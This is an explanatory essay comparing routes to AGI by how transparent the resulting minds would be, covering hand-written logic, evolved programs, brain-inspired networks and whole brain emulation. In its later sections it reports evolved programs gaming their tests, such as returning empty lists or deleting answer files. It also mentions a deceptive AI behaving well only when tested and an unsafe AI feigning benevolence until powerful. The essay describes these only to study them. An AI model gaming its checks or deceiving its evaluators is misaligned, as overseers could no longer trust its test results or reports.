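# Ranking Routes to AGI by Transparency: Designed, Evolved, Brain-Inspired and Emulated Minds

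## What are the routes, and what does it mean for a mind to be transparent?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Before 2015, when most writers on the subject thought such a machine was decades away, philosophers and AI researchers compared ways to build one. Programmers could write it by hand, or a computer could evolve it by trial and error. Engineers could also borrow some of the brain's working principles, or scan one person's brain and run a copy as software. Several of these writers ranked the routes by safety, based partly on transparency, which is how much people can learn by looking inside a system about what it computes, why it acts as it does and what it aims at.

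Suppose four machines, one from each route, work as hospital pharmacists and have all given the same answer to every question they've been asked. An inspector looks inside them. The hand-written machine contains statements in a formal language, including a list of goals and a rule against giving aspirin to a patient on warfarin without a doctor's confirmation. The evolved machine contains a long program that no person wrote, and she can read every line without seeing which lines matter. She recognises the general plan of the brain-inspired machine, since its builders took it from neuroscience, but its knowledge of drugs is stored in millions of numbers. The last machine, an emulation, contains a map of one person's neurons. She can learn very little from the map about what the machine knows about drugs, though she could ask the person's former colleagues what he was like.

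She cannot tell from their matching answers what each machine would do with a question nobody has asked yet. The same difficulty arises with simulated animals. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes a preprint in which Brunton, Abe and colleagues used a neural network based on the wiring of a nematode worm to steer the digital body of a fruit fly. Two weeks earlier Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, had released a video of what it called an uploaded fly brain driving a fly's body in a virtual world. Someone who judged only by the moving body could not be sure whether the wiring behind it came from a fly or a worm.

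### The four routes

In designed AI, people write the system's knowledge, reasoning and goals in a form that they can read. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, describes the most familiar version. Programmers write facts and methods of reasoning as logical statements, usually by hand, and the rules of the logic give each statement one exact meaning. In The Conversation, Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to popularize these comparisons, described a more mathematical version in which researchers would work out intelligence from first principles, with little or no help from biology.

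Evolved AI is produced by repeated random variation and selection, with little human choice of its internal workings. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, explains one such method, genetic programming. The computer starts with a large pool of code fragments, joins them into programs and runs the programs on a task. It then takes the fittest programs, randomly swaps pieces between them, mutates some of the pieces and repeats the process. People choose the task and the scoring, but nothing in the procedure favours programs that people could understand. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argued that this route could produce a mind, because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and people, who have some foresight, should in principle be able to do it much faster.

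Neuromorphic AI borrows some principles of the brain without copying any particular person's brain. (Neuromorphic chips, hardware with neuron-like circuits, are a separate subject.) Bostrom listed some principles already known: the brain is a neural network, it learns from reward, and it processes perceptions in a hierarchy. Researchers might need only a few more before programmers could build a working machine without copying the brain's untidy biological detail.

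A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. The builders would preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and photograph the slices through microscopes. Software would trace the neurons and their connections from the images, and the builders would combine the resulting map with models of how each type of neuron works and run the result on a large computer. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the standard early study of the idea, distinguishes emulation from simulation. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t and I its input. The system moves to its next state by some rule, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and produces an output, O(t) = g(x(t)). A simulation only has to reproduce the outputs, while an emulation must also follow the same internal rule f, though its states may be labelled differently. In the pharmacist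 example, all four pharmacists produce the same outputs O, and the inspector wants to know about the internal rule f.

Work towards brain emulation has so far focused on small animals. In 2026 the Janelia research campus, with support from Google, released a wiring map of the male fruit fly's central nervous system. The map covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimated in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

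### Neural networks and gradient descent

A neural network is made of simple connected units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a stored number called a weight, then adds up the products. It passes the result to units in the next layer, usually after a small adjustment such as turning negative sums into zero. The network's behavior depends on its weights, and a large network has billions of them.

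A gradient-trained network gets its weights from many small corrections that each reduce a measured error. One correction is easy to follow by hand. Take a single unit with inputs 1 and 2 and weights 0.5 and 0.25, and ignore the adjustment. Its output is (0.5 × 1) + (0.25 × 2) = 1. Suppose the right answer was 2. If the error is the square of the shortfall, the error is 1. Calculus now gives, for each weight, the rate at which the error would change if that weight rose slightly. This rate is the gradient. It comes to −2 for the weight on the first input and −4 for the weight on the second, so raising either weight would reduce the error, and raising the one on the second input would reduce it twice as fast. Gradient descent then applies one rule to both:

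new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient)

With a step size of 0.05 the weights become 0.6 and 0.45. The output rises to 1.5 and the error falls to 0.25. Training a large network repeats this over a very large number of examples, correcting every weight each time.

People wrote the one-line rule, but the system learned the 0.6 and 0.45. Creel therefore counts at least two algorithms in any machine learning system, the one that guides the learning and the one that the system learns. An inspector may know everything about the learning rule and almost nothing about what it produces.

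A unit with only two weights is still easy to inspect. Another unit with weights of 1.5 and 0 would match the trained unit's output of 1.5 for inputs 1 and 2, so a test on that example cannot tell them apart. Reading the weights can, because a weight of 0 means that the unit ignores its second input. If that input changes from 2 to 4, the trained unit outputs 2.4, while the other still outputs 1.5. The weights of a network with billions of them can also be read. But in 2013 MIRI, quoting a 1999 paper by Rodvold, reported the view that inspecting a real network's weights generally tells its developers little about why it gave a certain result.

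### Synthetic does not mean designed

Synthetic AI is AI that people build without copying the brain. The Foresight Institute's *More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit*, for example, sorted the speakers at a conference on the future of AI into those who favoured "the synthetic approach" and those who favoured brain emulation. The term doesn't indicate whether anyone can read the resulting system, which may consist of hand-written rules or be learned entirely from data.

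Early comparisons often treated the two ideas as one. In *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 study guide to Bostrom's book, Katja Grace introduced the artificial intelligence route as "developing intelligent algorithms by hand". A few paragraphs later, the guide reports that a human-level AI would probably have learning as a central feature, and that people might find one by rerunning evolution in software. Neither learning nor evolution is work by hand in the sense that matters to an inspector. Chalmers had earlier been more careful, listing direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution as separate possibilities and doubting that direct programming would be the one to succeed.

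If "synthetic" is taken to mean "designed", arguments about hand-written systems get applied to learned ones, which are then credited with a legibility they lack. A programmer who writes a decision-making system directly can also write its utility function, the formula that scores outcomes and so determines what the system pursues. Chalmers pointed out that when a system is learned or evolved, its builders do not directly control its final state. They can reward or select for certain kinds of action and hope that suitable goals come with them. Gradient-trained networks are the obvious candidates for this mistake, although how to classify them is disputed.

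### Four things that "transparent" can mean

Access is the ability to read, copy and change every part of a system, whether or not anyone understands it. Anyone who holds a computer program's files has this access with almost no extra effort. Nobody has it for a living brain, and a wiring map does not provide it. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that such a map counts the connections between neurons but leaves out the strength of each connection, the time a signal takes to cross it and the electrical properties of each neuron. A finished emulation would need values for all of these, so its owner would have access to the copy that no neuroscientist has to the original brain.

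Understanding is knowing what the parts do and how they bring about the behaviour. Creel distinguishes this from reading, since someone may be able to read a program's code and still not see how it produces its result. She also divides understanding into three levels: knowing which algorithm a program carries out, how the code carries it out, and what happened on a particular run with its hardware and data. Understanding a program at one level does not guarantee understanding it at another. The case for emulation depends on the gap between reading and understanding. Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis was that builders need only a complete database of low-level detail and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. They thought it entirely possible to have all of that and gain no insight into how the parts produce intelligence. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher,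 made the point about minds in general, commenting on Katja Grace's post that it may be very hard to understand what a roughly human-level intelligence is doing, even for people who built it or can watch it think.

Predicting how a system will behave in its current form is a separate ability, and it does not always require looking inside. People predict what their friends and colleagues will do every day with no knowledge of their neurons. Similarly, a long record of tests lets people predict a machine's behaviour, as long as new questions resemble those already tested.

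Predicting how a system will behave after it changes or grows is much harder. This kind of prediction worried these writers most, because they expected AGI to be improved, or to improve itself, soon after it appeared. Bostrom wanted developers to be able to prove theorems about how a system would behave as it became more intelligent. Chalmers regarded such proofs as an ideal to aim for, but thought it optimistic to expect them for the first AGI.

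The emulated pharmacist shows that access, understanding and prediction can differ widely for the same mind. Her owners can search, copy and edit every stored value, so they have complete access, but they understand almost nothing about how her mind works. MIRI remarked that an emulation built in 2013 would have been mostly a black box because neuroscience had barely begun to explain the brain. It expected neuroscience to advance before anyone built an emulation, and a working emulation to speed up that progress. People who worked with the original woman know her habits and temper, so they may be able to predict the unmodified emulation quite well. But if the owners added neurons to one region of her brain to improve her memory, neither knowing the original nor having access to the stored values would help them predict the result. Chalmers warned that even a system that starts with values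 people approve of may lose them as it is enhanced.

It is also possible to understand a system without being able to predict its behavior in detail. Sandberg and Bostrom cite work showing that a system of only three neurons can behave chaotically, so that two almost identical starting states eventually lead to quite different ones. An inspector could know the exact rule each neuron follows and still be unable to predict what the three will be doing much later. She could still know the range of things they might do, which is often what matters for safety.

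### Who ranked the routes, and on what grounds

The comparisons came from a small circle around Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, MIRI (called the Singularity Institute until 2013) and MIRI's conferences, with Chalmers as an interested outsider. They were meant to help funders and researchers decide which route to encourage early, in case several led to AGI and some were safer than others. Nobody had built any of the machines being ranked, and Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him.

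Some AI researchers did not take every route seriously. The reading group guide describes a survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller that asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Whole brain emulation was one of the answers chosen by 46% of participants at AGI conferences, but by none of the respondents from the hundred most cited authors in AI.

Writers usually compared the routes by safety, which includes more than transparency. Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, mentions an informal poll at a workshop linked to the 2009 Singularity Summit, where the vast majority of participants thought that emulation would allow a safer entrance to AGI. This result does not show that anyone expected emulations to be easy to understand. Chalmers favoured human-based systems (emulations and enhanced humans), chiefly because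 they would probably keep the basic values of the people they came from. He added that there is something to be said for creating AI that we understand, but he largely meant that we are familiar with human beings and their failings.

Comparisons of the routes have also considered the speed of change. Chalmers observed that emulation alone is not clearly a way to reach greater intelligence, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than a less accurate one. Separately, he proposed that builders limit the growth of early systems to give themselves time to study each generation before making the next. A slow route gives inspectors more time to study a system but does not make the system easier to understand. Bostrom's comparison of emulations with AI weighed motives and pace as well as understanding. Someone could therefore rank emulation first for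 its human values and slower start, and consistently hold that an emulated brain would be the hardest of the four machines to understand.

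## Why was designed AI expected to be the easiest to inspect?

Supporters favoured designed AI mainly because they thought an inspector could check a mind written as logical statements, rather than because of inherited values. Since each statement has a fixed meaning, she could trace any conclusion back to the statements behind it. She could even prove that some kinds of misbehaviour would never happen.

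### A decision traced through three rules

Suppose the hand-written pharmacist stores two facts, that warfarin slows blood clotting and that aspirin does too. It applies three rules, always in this order:

- Risk rule: if a patient takes a drug that slows clotting and an order would add another, mark the order as risky.
- Hold rule: if an order is risky and no doctor has confirmed it, put it on hold.
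- Dispensing rule: dispense any order that is not on hold.

A patient on warfarin brings in a prescription for aspirin, and the machine holds it. To find out why, the inspector works backwards. Only the hold rule can hold an order, so the order must have been marked as risky and not confirmed by a doctor. Only the risk rule marks orders as risky, and it applied because the machine's memory lists both drugs as slowing clotting. Nothing else in the machine affects the decision, so her explanation is complete. She also knows that a doctor's confirmation would have released the aspirin.

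She can also prove that the machine never dispenses a risky order that no doctor has confirmed. The hold rule puts any such order on hold, the dispensing rule skips it, and no other rule dispenses anything. This argument covers every patient and drug. Testing would be much slower, because a pharmacy with 1,000 drugs has 499,500 pairs to try, and some faults might appear only when a patient takes three drugs together.

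The proof does not cover mistakes in the facts. Suppose nobody has entered the fact that ibuprofen also interferes with clotting. If the same patient orders ibuprofen, the machine dispenses it. The proof is still valid, because the machine never marked the order as risky.

### The 2013 survey and its predecessors

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, set out this argument at length in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. He presented it as a common view in order to raise difficulties with it. The argument starts with the limits of testing. Muehlhauser quoted Nusser, who wrote in 2009 that engineers in safety-related fields distrust neural networks, even when they are very accurate on the available data, because nobody can feasibly show that they will perform well on every possible input. People who can see inside a system have other ways to check it.

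Muehlhauser arranged systems on a spectrum from black boxes to transparent systems. People know a black box only by its inputs, its outputs and the relationship between them. He put the human brain near the black-box end, along with neural networks and most complex products of evolutionary algorithms. Decision trees, which reach a verdict through a series of simple questions, are easier to inspect, as are Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables and the probabilities that link them. Even when a computer has learned one of these from data, an auditor may be able to discover why it made a particular judgement. Logic-based systems are near the transparent end. He warned that some technically transparent systems are so complex that they might as well be black boxes.

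He also favored logical methods because a logical language can describe a machine that reflects on its own reasons, for example by storing the assumptions behind each piece of data. Some logic-based systems also suit formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a formal specification. Engineers had already verified all or part of some flight controls, rail controls, pacemakers and compilers this way. Such proofs can expose faults that occur in rare combinations of conditions, which testers easily miss.

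The view is much older than MIRI, as Muehlhauser's sources show. In 1977 Margaret Boden compared AI researchers to the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who knew enough magic to start the brooms but not enough to stop them. To keep humans in control, she wanted programs to be "intelligible and explicit". Galliers argued in 1988 that a theory written as logical axioms is open to examination, so people can find the parts that contradict each other or behave unexpectedly. She thought ordinary code for problem-solving agents often lacked this advantage, because the agents' properties are implicit in the whole system and nobody can isolate the effect of one part. Whitby, in 1996, thought the safety problems of older AI, built from rules and search, were "as nothing" beside those of neural networks and genetic algorithms. People could test the newer programs on many cases, but would not typically know exactly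 how they worked.

Nusser reported that the methods with the best predictive performance were usually hard to interpret, while rule systems, decision trees and linear models were easier to interpret but usually performed less well. Muehlhauser believed that this trade-off held widely, but he argued that reliability should come before capability in safety-critical systems, especially AGI. He recommended investing disproportionately in transparent methods and in ways of making opaque methods more transparent.

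The first half of that recommendation helps only if transparent methods can eventually produce AGI. In an online discussion of the survey, one reader asked MIRI how sure it was that a transparent program could be powerful enough. Muehlhauser's evidence could not settle this because it came from narrow systems.

### Thousands of readable rules

Muehlhauser doubted that systems would stay transparent as they grew. A logical system with 200 rules might be clearer than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but he was less sure about 100,000 of each. People can at least query a Bayesian network for the probability of a claim, while a large set of rules may offer no such summary. One reader objected that this works only if the network has a node for exactly what the questioner means.

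Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer maker, had run into the problem of scale in the 1980s with XCON, a rule-based program that configured its computer systems. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of the rules changed every year. The program still worked satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991) wrote in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* that maintaining it was "such a nightmare" that DEC developed a new rule language, RIME.

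The yearly turnover is weaker evidence of opacity than it looks. DEC estimated that 40–50% of the program's product knowledge changed each year (Wright, 1993), so many rules probably changed because the products did. Yen and colleagues gave stronger evidence, explaining that rules in large rule-based systems were hard to understand and modify because programmers had often not specified clearly what each one was for.

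Anyone could still read a single XCON rule, but it was hard to know what the rules would do together. Three rules form three pairs, while 6,200 form more than 19 million. Most pairs never interact, but a programmer has to know which ones do. Suppose a colleague gives the pharmacist a fourth rule, to dispense every order from the emergency department at once. The other three rules haven't changed, but the inspector's proof now fails because the new rule can dispense a risky order. It also matters which rule runs first. If the dispensing rule ran before the hold rule, the patient on warfarin would get the aspirin. Large systems use some policy to choose among competing rules, and Yen and colleagues thought rules would be more predictable if programmers stated that policy explicitly.

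### Proving a whole program correct

A proof can cover interactions that no reader could follow one by one. One example is the seL4 microkernel, which is not an AI but was written by hand and then proved correct as a whole. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware, and every other program depends on it. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes three levels: an abstract specification of what the kernel should do, a more detailed design, and a program in C. The team proved that the design does only what the specification allows and that the program does only what the design allows, using proof software called Isabelle to check every step. If the compiler, the hardware and a few unverified pieces work as assumed, the kernel can never crash or get stuck in an endless loop.

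The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and its proof has about 200,000 lines, or roughly 23 for each line of code. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, including about nine spent on tools and methods that other projects could use. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, estimated that the proof would fill 3,500 printed pages.

Before verification began in earnest, student projects using the seL4 kernel and an effort to move it to another type of processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C program. Verification uncovered another 144, mainly typing errors, misreadings of the specification and places that programmers had forgotten to update. seL4's *Fact Sheet* now lists 1.3 million lines of proof and reports no violation of a verified property since 2009.

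The proof made the kernel much more predictable, but it is not itself easy to understand. According to Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, no one on the team could keep all of it in their head, and it was far too large and technical to check by hand. An inspector can, however, let a computer check the proof and then read the abstract specification herself, which is a third of the size of the C code and uses simpler concepts. She still has to decide whether the specification describes the right behavior. Klein and colleagues acknowledged that their proof does not guarantee this, and the pharmacist that dispenses ibuprofen has the same weakness.

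Changes to the kernel are another difficulty, especially for anyone who hopes to prove things about an AI that keeps improving. Small local optimisations to seL4 took little effort to re-verify. But one new feature, which changed less than 5% of the code, broke assumptions that much of the proof relied on, and repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original effort. The theorems Bostrom hoped for would have to hold after improvements that probably change far more than 5% of a system.

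An AGI would also act in a much less orderly environment than a kernel does. Muehlhauser quoted John Fox's 1993 warning that formal methods are only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate the conditions and hazards of use. Fox thought every real system is open to unpredictable events to some extent.

### Labels, categories and viewing tools

Muehlhauser also wondered whether labels like "logic-based" and "Bayesian network" predict transparency, since programmers can in principle express the same probabilistic model in either form. He conceded that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes may be no clearer than a large neural network if its nodes don't match human concepts.

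Logical symbols can be just as empty. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticised AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL. Researchers who use such names assume what they still have to show. He advised them to call the main loop G0034 instead, and see whether they could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later listed "the lure of wishful mnemonics" among common fallacies about AI, as the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts.

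His test can be applied to the pharmacist. If the programmers replace the word "risky" with G0034 throughout, the machine still holds the same orders. The inspector can still guess what the symbol means, because it applies when two clotting drugs appear together and leads to a hold. If the programmers also replace "drug", "clotting" and "doctor", the inspector is left with a pattern that could describe almost anything. The rules of logic fix how each symbol affects the others, but only people connect "slows clotting" with blood, and they can make that connection badly. The fixed meanings in the original argument therefore cover only how the symbols affect one another.

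Helpful names can make inspection worse. In the discussion of MIRI's survey, one reader argued that reviewers trust a function's name and stop testing the function, although later programmers may have given it extra jobs that it occasionally gets wrong. This reader preferred that separate teams test programs without seeing the source code. Another reader answered with the example of quicksort, a common sorting method. It sorts a million randomly ordered items in very roughly 20 million steps, but certain rare orderings push that towards a trillion, and 1,000 random tests would probably miss them. An attacker who studied the program could construct such an ordering. Formal analysis of the code can also find one, without relying on the names.

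Formal analysis does not require a hand-written system, however. Consider the small neural unit whose trained weights were 0.6 and 0.45. If both inputs stay between 0 and 2, its output must stay between 0 and 2.1, and nobody needs to know what the unit is for to prove it. In MIRI's *Armando Tacchella on Safety in Future AI Systems*, Tacchella, an Italian computer scientist, explains how he and Luca Pulina did something similar for small neural networks with one hidden layer:

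1. They replaced the network with an approximation that takes a range of inputs and returns a range certain to contain the outputs.
2. They asked an automated prover whether those outputs could ever leave a safe range. If not, the real network was safe too.
3. If the prover found an unsafe case, they tried those inputs on the real network. Either the network really was faulty or the approximation was too rough, in which case they refined it and began again.

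Tacchella said that the method does not show which reasoning rule each neuron implements. A reader of Muehlhauser's survey had suggested that a system is transparent if people can write valid proofs about it. By that standard these networks were transparent, although nobody understood them. People can therefore write valid proofs about systems other than designed AI.

Muehlhauser left open how much of a system's transparency comes from the system itself and how much from the tools for viewing it. He mentioned Iran Air Flight 655, which American forces shot down partly because the user interface of a warship's Aegis missile system was unclear. An inspector can check the pharmacist's few rules with pen and paper. If she had thousands, she would depend on software to pick out the relevant ones, and her explanation would be only as good as the software's selection. Better viewing tools would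 also help people inspect learned systems, so they might reduce designed AI's advantage in transparency.

### Guarantees for minds that nobody can read

Muehlhauser noted that by 2013 programmers already used logical methods far less than machine learning. The leading AI systems of 2026 are gradient-trained networks. Nobody has built a designed AGI, so whether one would be as transparent as expected remains untested. However, engineers use some of the methods behind designed AI to verify a small part of a system, then use that part to restrain a large part that they cannot verify.

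Klein thought it infeasible at the time to prove full correctness for systems with millions of lines of code, and proposed this division instead. His example is a device that connects a terminal to either of two secret networks without letting information pass between them. Each connection runs through a copy of the Linux operating system, which has about a million lines of unverified code. A manager program of about 2,000 lines shuts down one copy, clears anything it could have stored and starts a fresh copy for the other network. The kernel stops each copy from reaching anything else. The analysis treats Linux as malicious, so only the kernel and the manager need to be trustworthy.

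*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a related approach for advanced AI, which adds three components to the AI itself. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it will not. For an AI pharmacist, the world model would predict bleeding for each combination of patient and drugs. The specification might allow one serious bleed per million orders, and the verifier would have to show that the AI stays within that rate. The approach does not require anyone to understand how the AI thinks.

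Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A million safe miles may be weak evidence that a driverless car is safe if human drivers later learn to behave more aggressively around it. A deceptive AI might detect tests and behave well only during them. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the present situation with bridge-building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports their case for theory, but a bridge engineer can list the loads on a bridge much more completely than anyone can list what an AGI might do.

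The world model is therefore the hardest part to supply. It has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, which is a much larger version of the problem Fox described. The specification is also hard to write, because words like "harm" and "cause" are difficult to define formally. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications at once, or learning them. But if a neural network learned the specification, inspectors would have another opaque system to examine.

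The proofs may turn out to be easier to get. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude and written in 17 million lines of the proof language Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People could not yet follow the proof. The 265-page guide that Rubinstein (2026) posted on *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove.

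A certificate for an AI system could likewise assure an inspector that the system meets its specification without helping her see why. Writing the proof took most of the effort in seL4, and AI may now be able to do much of that work. People would still have to judge whether the specification and the world model are right. No developer has yet released a leading general-purpose AI system with such a guarantee.

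## Why were evolved minds expected to be hard to understand?

Before 2015, several writers expected evolved minds to be hard to understand because nobody has a purpose in mind for their parts. The designers of an AI do have a purpose in mind for each rule they write, and they can record it for whoever inspects the system. The same writers also complained that an evolved system could pass all its tests without doing what its builders meant, which is a separate problem because a system can be easy to understand and still do the wrong thing, or the reverse.

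### One round of evolution

An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of candidates, discards the worst and makes altered copies of the best. Suppose programmers want to evolve a program that doubles a number, x. They test each candidate on the inputs 1, 2 and 3, for which the right answers are 2, 4 and 6, and add up how far off its answers are. A round might go like this:

1. The computer assembles a population of four random programs: x + 1, x × x, x − 1 and the constant 5.
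2. It tests them. The program x + 1 returns 2, 3 and 4, so its total error is 3. The others have errors of 4, 9 and 5.
3. It selects the two best, x + 1 and x × x, as parents.
4. It mutates a copy of one parent at random. If x + 1 becomes x + 2, the error falls to 2.
5. It recombines the parents by moving a random piece of one into the other. If an x from x × x replaces the 1 in x + 1, the result is x + x, which has no error.

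The children join the population, and the computer returns to the second step.

Programs survive based only on their answers to the test. The program x + x + 7 × (x − x) also returns 2, 4 and 6, so it scores as well as x + x, and nothing in the loop removes the useless part.

Useless code may even help a program's descendants survive mutation. Suppose every child gets one mutation in a random place, and a mutation to any part the program needs is fatal. If a program has three parts and needs them all, none of its children will work. With nine useless parts added, about three-quarters of its children will work. Programmers can penalize length when they score programs, but a short program can still be hard to understand.

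### Finding the parts that matter

MIRI's survey quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who wrote in 1998 that a genetic algorithm has to find candidates with high fitness but "is not told how that high fitness is to be attained". She reported that evolved programs were often very long, with many irrelevant components attached to the working core. Finding that core by hand usually took a lot of effort and was sometimes almost impossible. She compared this to the task biologists face with the products of natural evolution, such as people.

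The inspector has this difficulty with the evolved pharmacist, even though she can read every line of it. She could try disabling one line at a time and checking whether the answers change. Adrian Thompson, an engineer at the University of Sussex, did something similar to an evolved electronic circuit in the 1990s. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* describes how he evolved the circuit and how he tried to work out what it was doing.

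Thompson used a chip whose wiring a computer can change by rewriting the chip's memory. He used a 10 × 10 corner of its 64 × 64 grid of cells. A string of 1,800 bits determined what each of the 100 cells did and how it connected to its neighbours. The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1 kHz from one of 10 kHz by holding its output at 5 volts for one and zero for the other. This would be easy with a clock to time the input, but Thompson provided none. Each cell passed on a signal within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones repeated. Many people thought the task was impossible.

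Thompson began with 50 random strings. The computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones and scored the circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two frequencies. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The computer bred the other 49 from parents it picked at random, favouring high scorers, and each child had 2.7 mutations on average. The best circuit in the first generation put out 5 volts whatever the tone. By generation 3,500, the best circuit's output looked right on an oscilloscope apart from rare stray spikes, which disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped after about 5,000 generations, which had taken two to three weeks.

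He then traced the wiring and found that only about half of the cells had any connected path to the output. Next, a program picked cells at random and froze them at a constant value, leaving each one frozen if the score didn't drop. This left 32 cells he could not freeze without harming the circuit. Some of them had no connected path to the output. One of these cells' own result wasn't sent anywhere, yet freezing the cell badly damaged performance. Thompson thought that these cells probably affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he didn't establish which.

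Thompson also explained why no engineer would have built such a circuit. Engineers divide a circuit into parts that they can understand separately, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat this at higher and higher levels. Without these restrictions, they would need equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once. The evolutionary algorithm didn't need the restrictions because it only measured results. But they also help people understand a circuit after it is built, and Thompson's was hard to follow even though it had only 32 working cells.

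Freezing parts one at a time can miss parts that matter. The automatic test missed several cells in one corner because each had such a small effect, although freezing them all together made a noticeable difference. Thompson had to watch the oscilloscope for minutes at a time to catch the occasional spike. In the evolved pharmacist, a line that matters only when a patient takes three particular drugs would look useless in almost every test.

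Even all 1,800 bits did not completely describe the circuit. When Thompson loaded them into another corner of the same chip, the score fell by about 7%. The output also faltered when he warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. He proposed scoring future circuits on about ten chips at different temperatures, which might make them more predictable but no easier to understand.

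Software doesn't normally depend on the physics of one chip in this way, so Thompson's circuit is probably harder to understand than an evolved program would be. Even so, Thompson had worked out which cells mattered and had a plausible guess about how the strangest ones affected the circuit. His colleague Inman Harvey therefore went further than the evidence when he told the science magazine Discover that nobody can analyse how evolved robots work.

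### Passing the test without doing the job

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, made the second complaint most clearly. Yudkowsky (2008) used the word "opaque" only for neural networks. He objected to evolutionary programming because it does not precisely preserve its target in the code it generates. The code usually does what the programmers asked under the circumstances they tested, but it "may also do something else on the side". He wanted an AI that could improve itself repeatedly while keeping exactly the same goal, and he thought evolutionary programming was intrinsically unsuited to producing one.

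Researchers who use evolutionary algorithms have many stories of this kind, and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 of them. One concerns GenProg, which repairs software by evolving changes to its code and scoring each version by the number of tests it passes. Researchers gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order. In another experiment, programs were scored on how closely their output matched the right answers, which were stored in files. One evolved program deleted the files, and because of the way the test worked, it and all its competitors then received perfect scores.

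In another experiment, simulated animals had to learn which foods were poisonous. The best evolved neural networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what the animals sensed. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by reversing whatever had happened last time. They fixed this by randomizing the order.

Lehman and colleagues chose the stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection cannot show how often evolution goes wrong. But they think the most common surprise in the field is probably that researchers selected something other than what they meant to select.

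The researchers could explain all three results once they looked. Anyone who reads a program that returns an empty list can see that it doesn't sort, and the food experiment became clear when the researchers examined the networks. Because inspection revealed faults that didn't show in the scores, these stories are good evidence for the second complaint but rather poor evidence for the first. They also show why the first matters, because a reader might never notice such a trick in a program as cluttered as the ones Mitchell described.

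Bostrom's *Superintelligence* called evolutionary selection "less promising" as a way to give an AI values, mainly because of the second complaint. The study guide *Superintelligence 20* gives the argument for it: evolution gave humans values that humans approve of, so people might be able to select for such values in software. Bostrom replied that a search may find something that passes the builders' formal test but isn't what they intended. They could avoid this with a test that captured everything they care about, but anyone who could write one would already have solved the problem.

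He had two further objections, neither of which depends on whether people can understand the result. The computer must run each candidate to score it, so a dangerous one might do harm during the test. And evolving humanlike minds might mean creating huge numbers that suffer along the way. Elsewhere in the book he did connect design with transparency, arguing that inspectors know where to look for a system's goals if it keeps its values separate from its beliefs. Nothing in an evolutionary algorithm favors that separation unless the test somehow rewards it.

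### What an evolved mind might want

Chalmers worried about where an evolved system's values would come from. He wrote that systems that evolve by maximising their own reproduction "are not especially likely to defer to other species such as ourselves". In the same year, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) predicted in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that evolved AIs would rather use resources to reproduce than to support humans. They added that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it became powerful. The prediction about reproduction concerns values rather than transparency, but if an AI imitated benevolence, its behaviour in tests would also be a poor guide to its aims.

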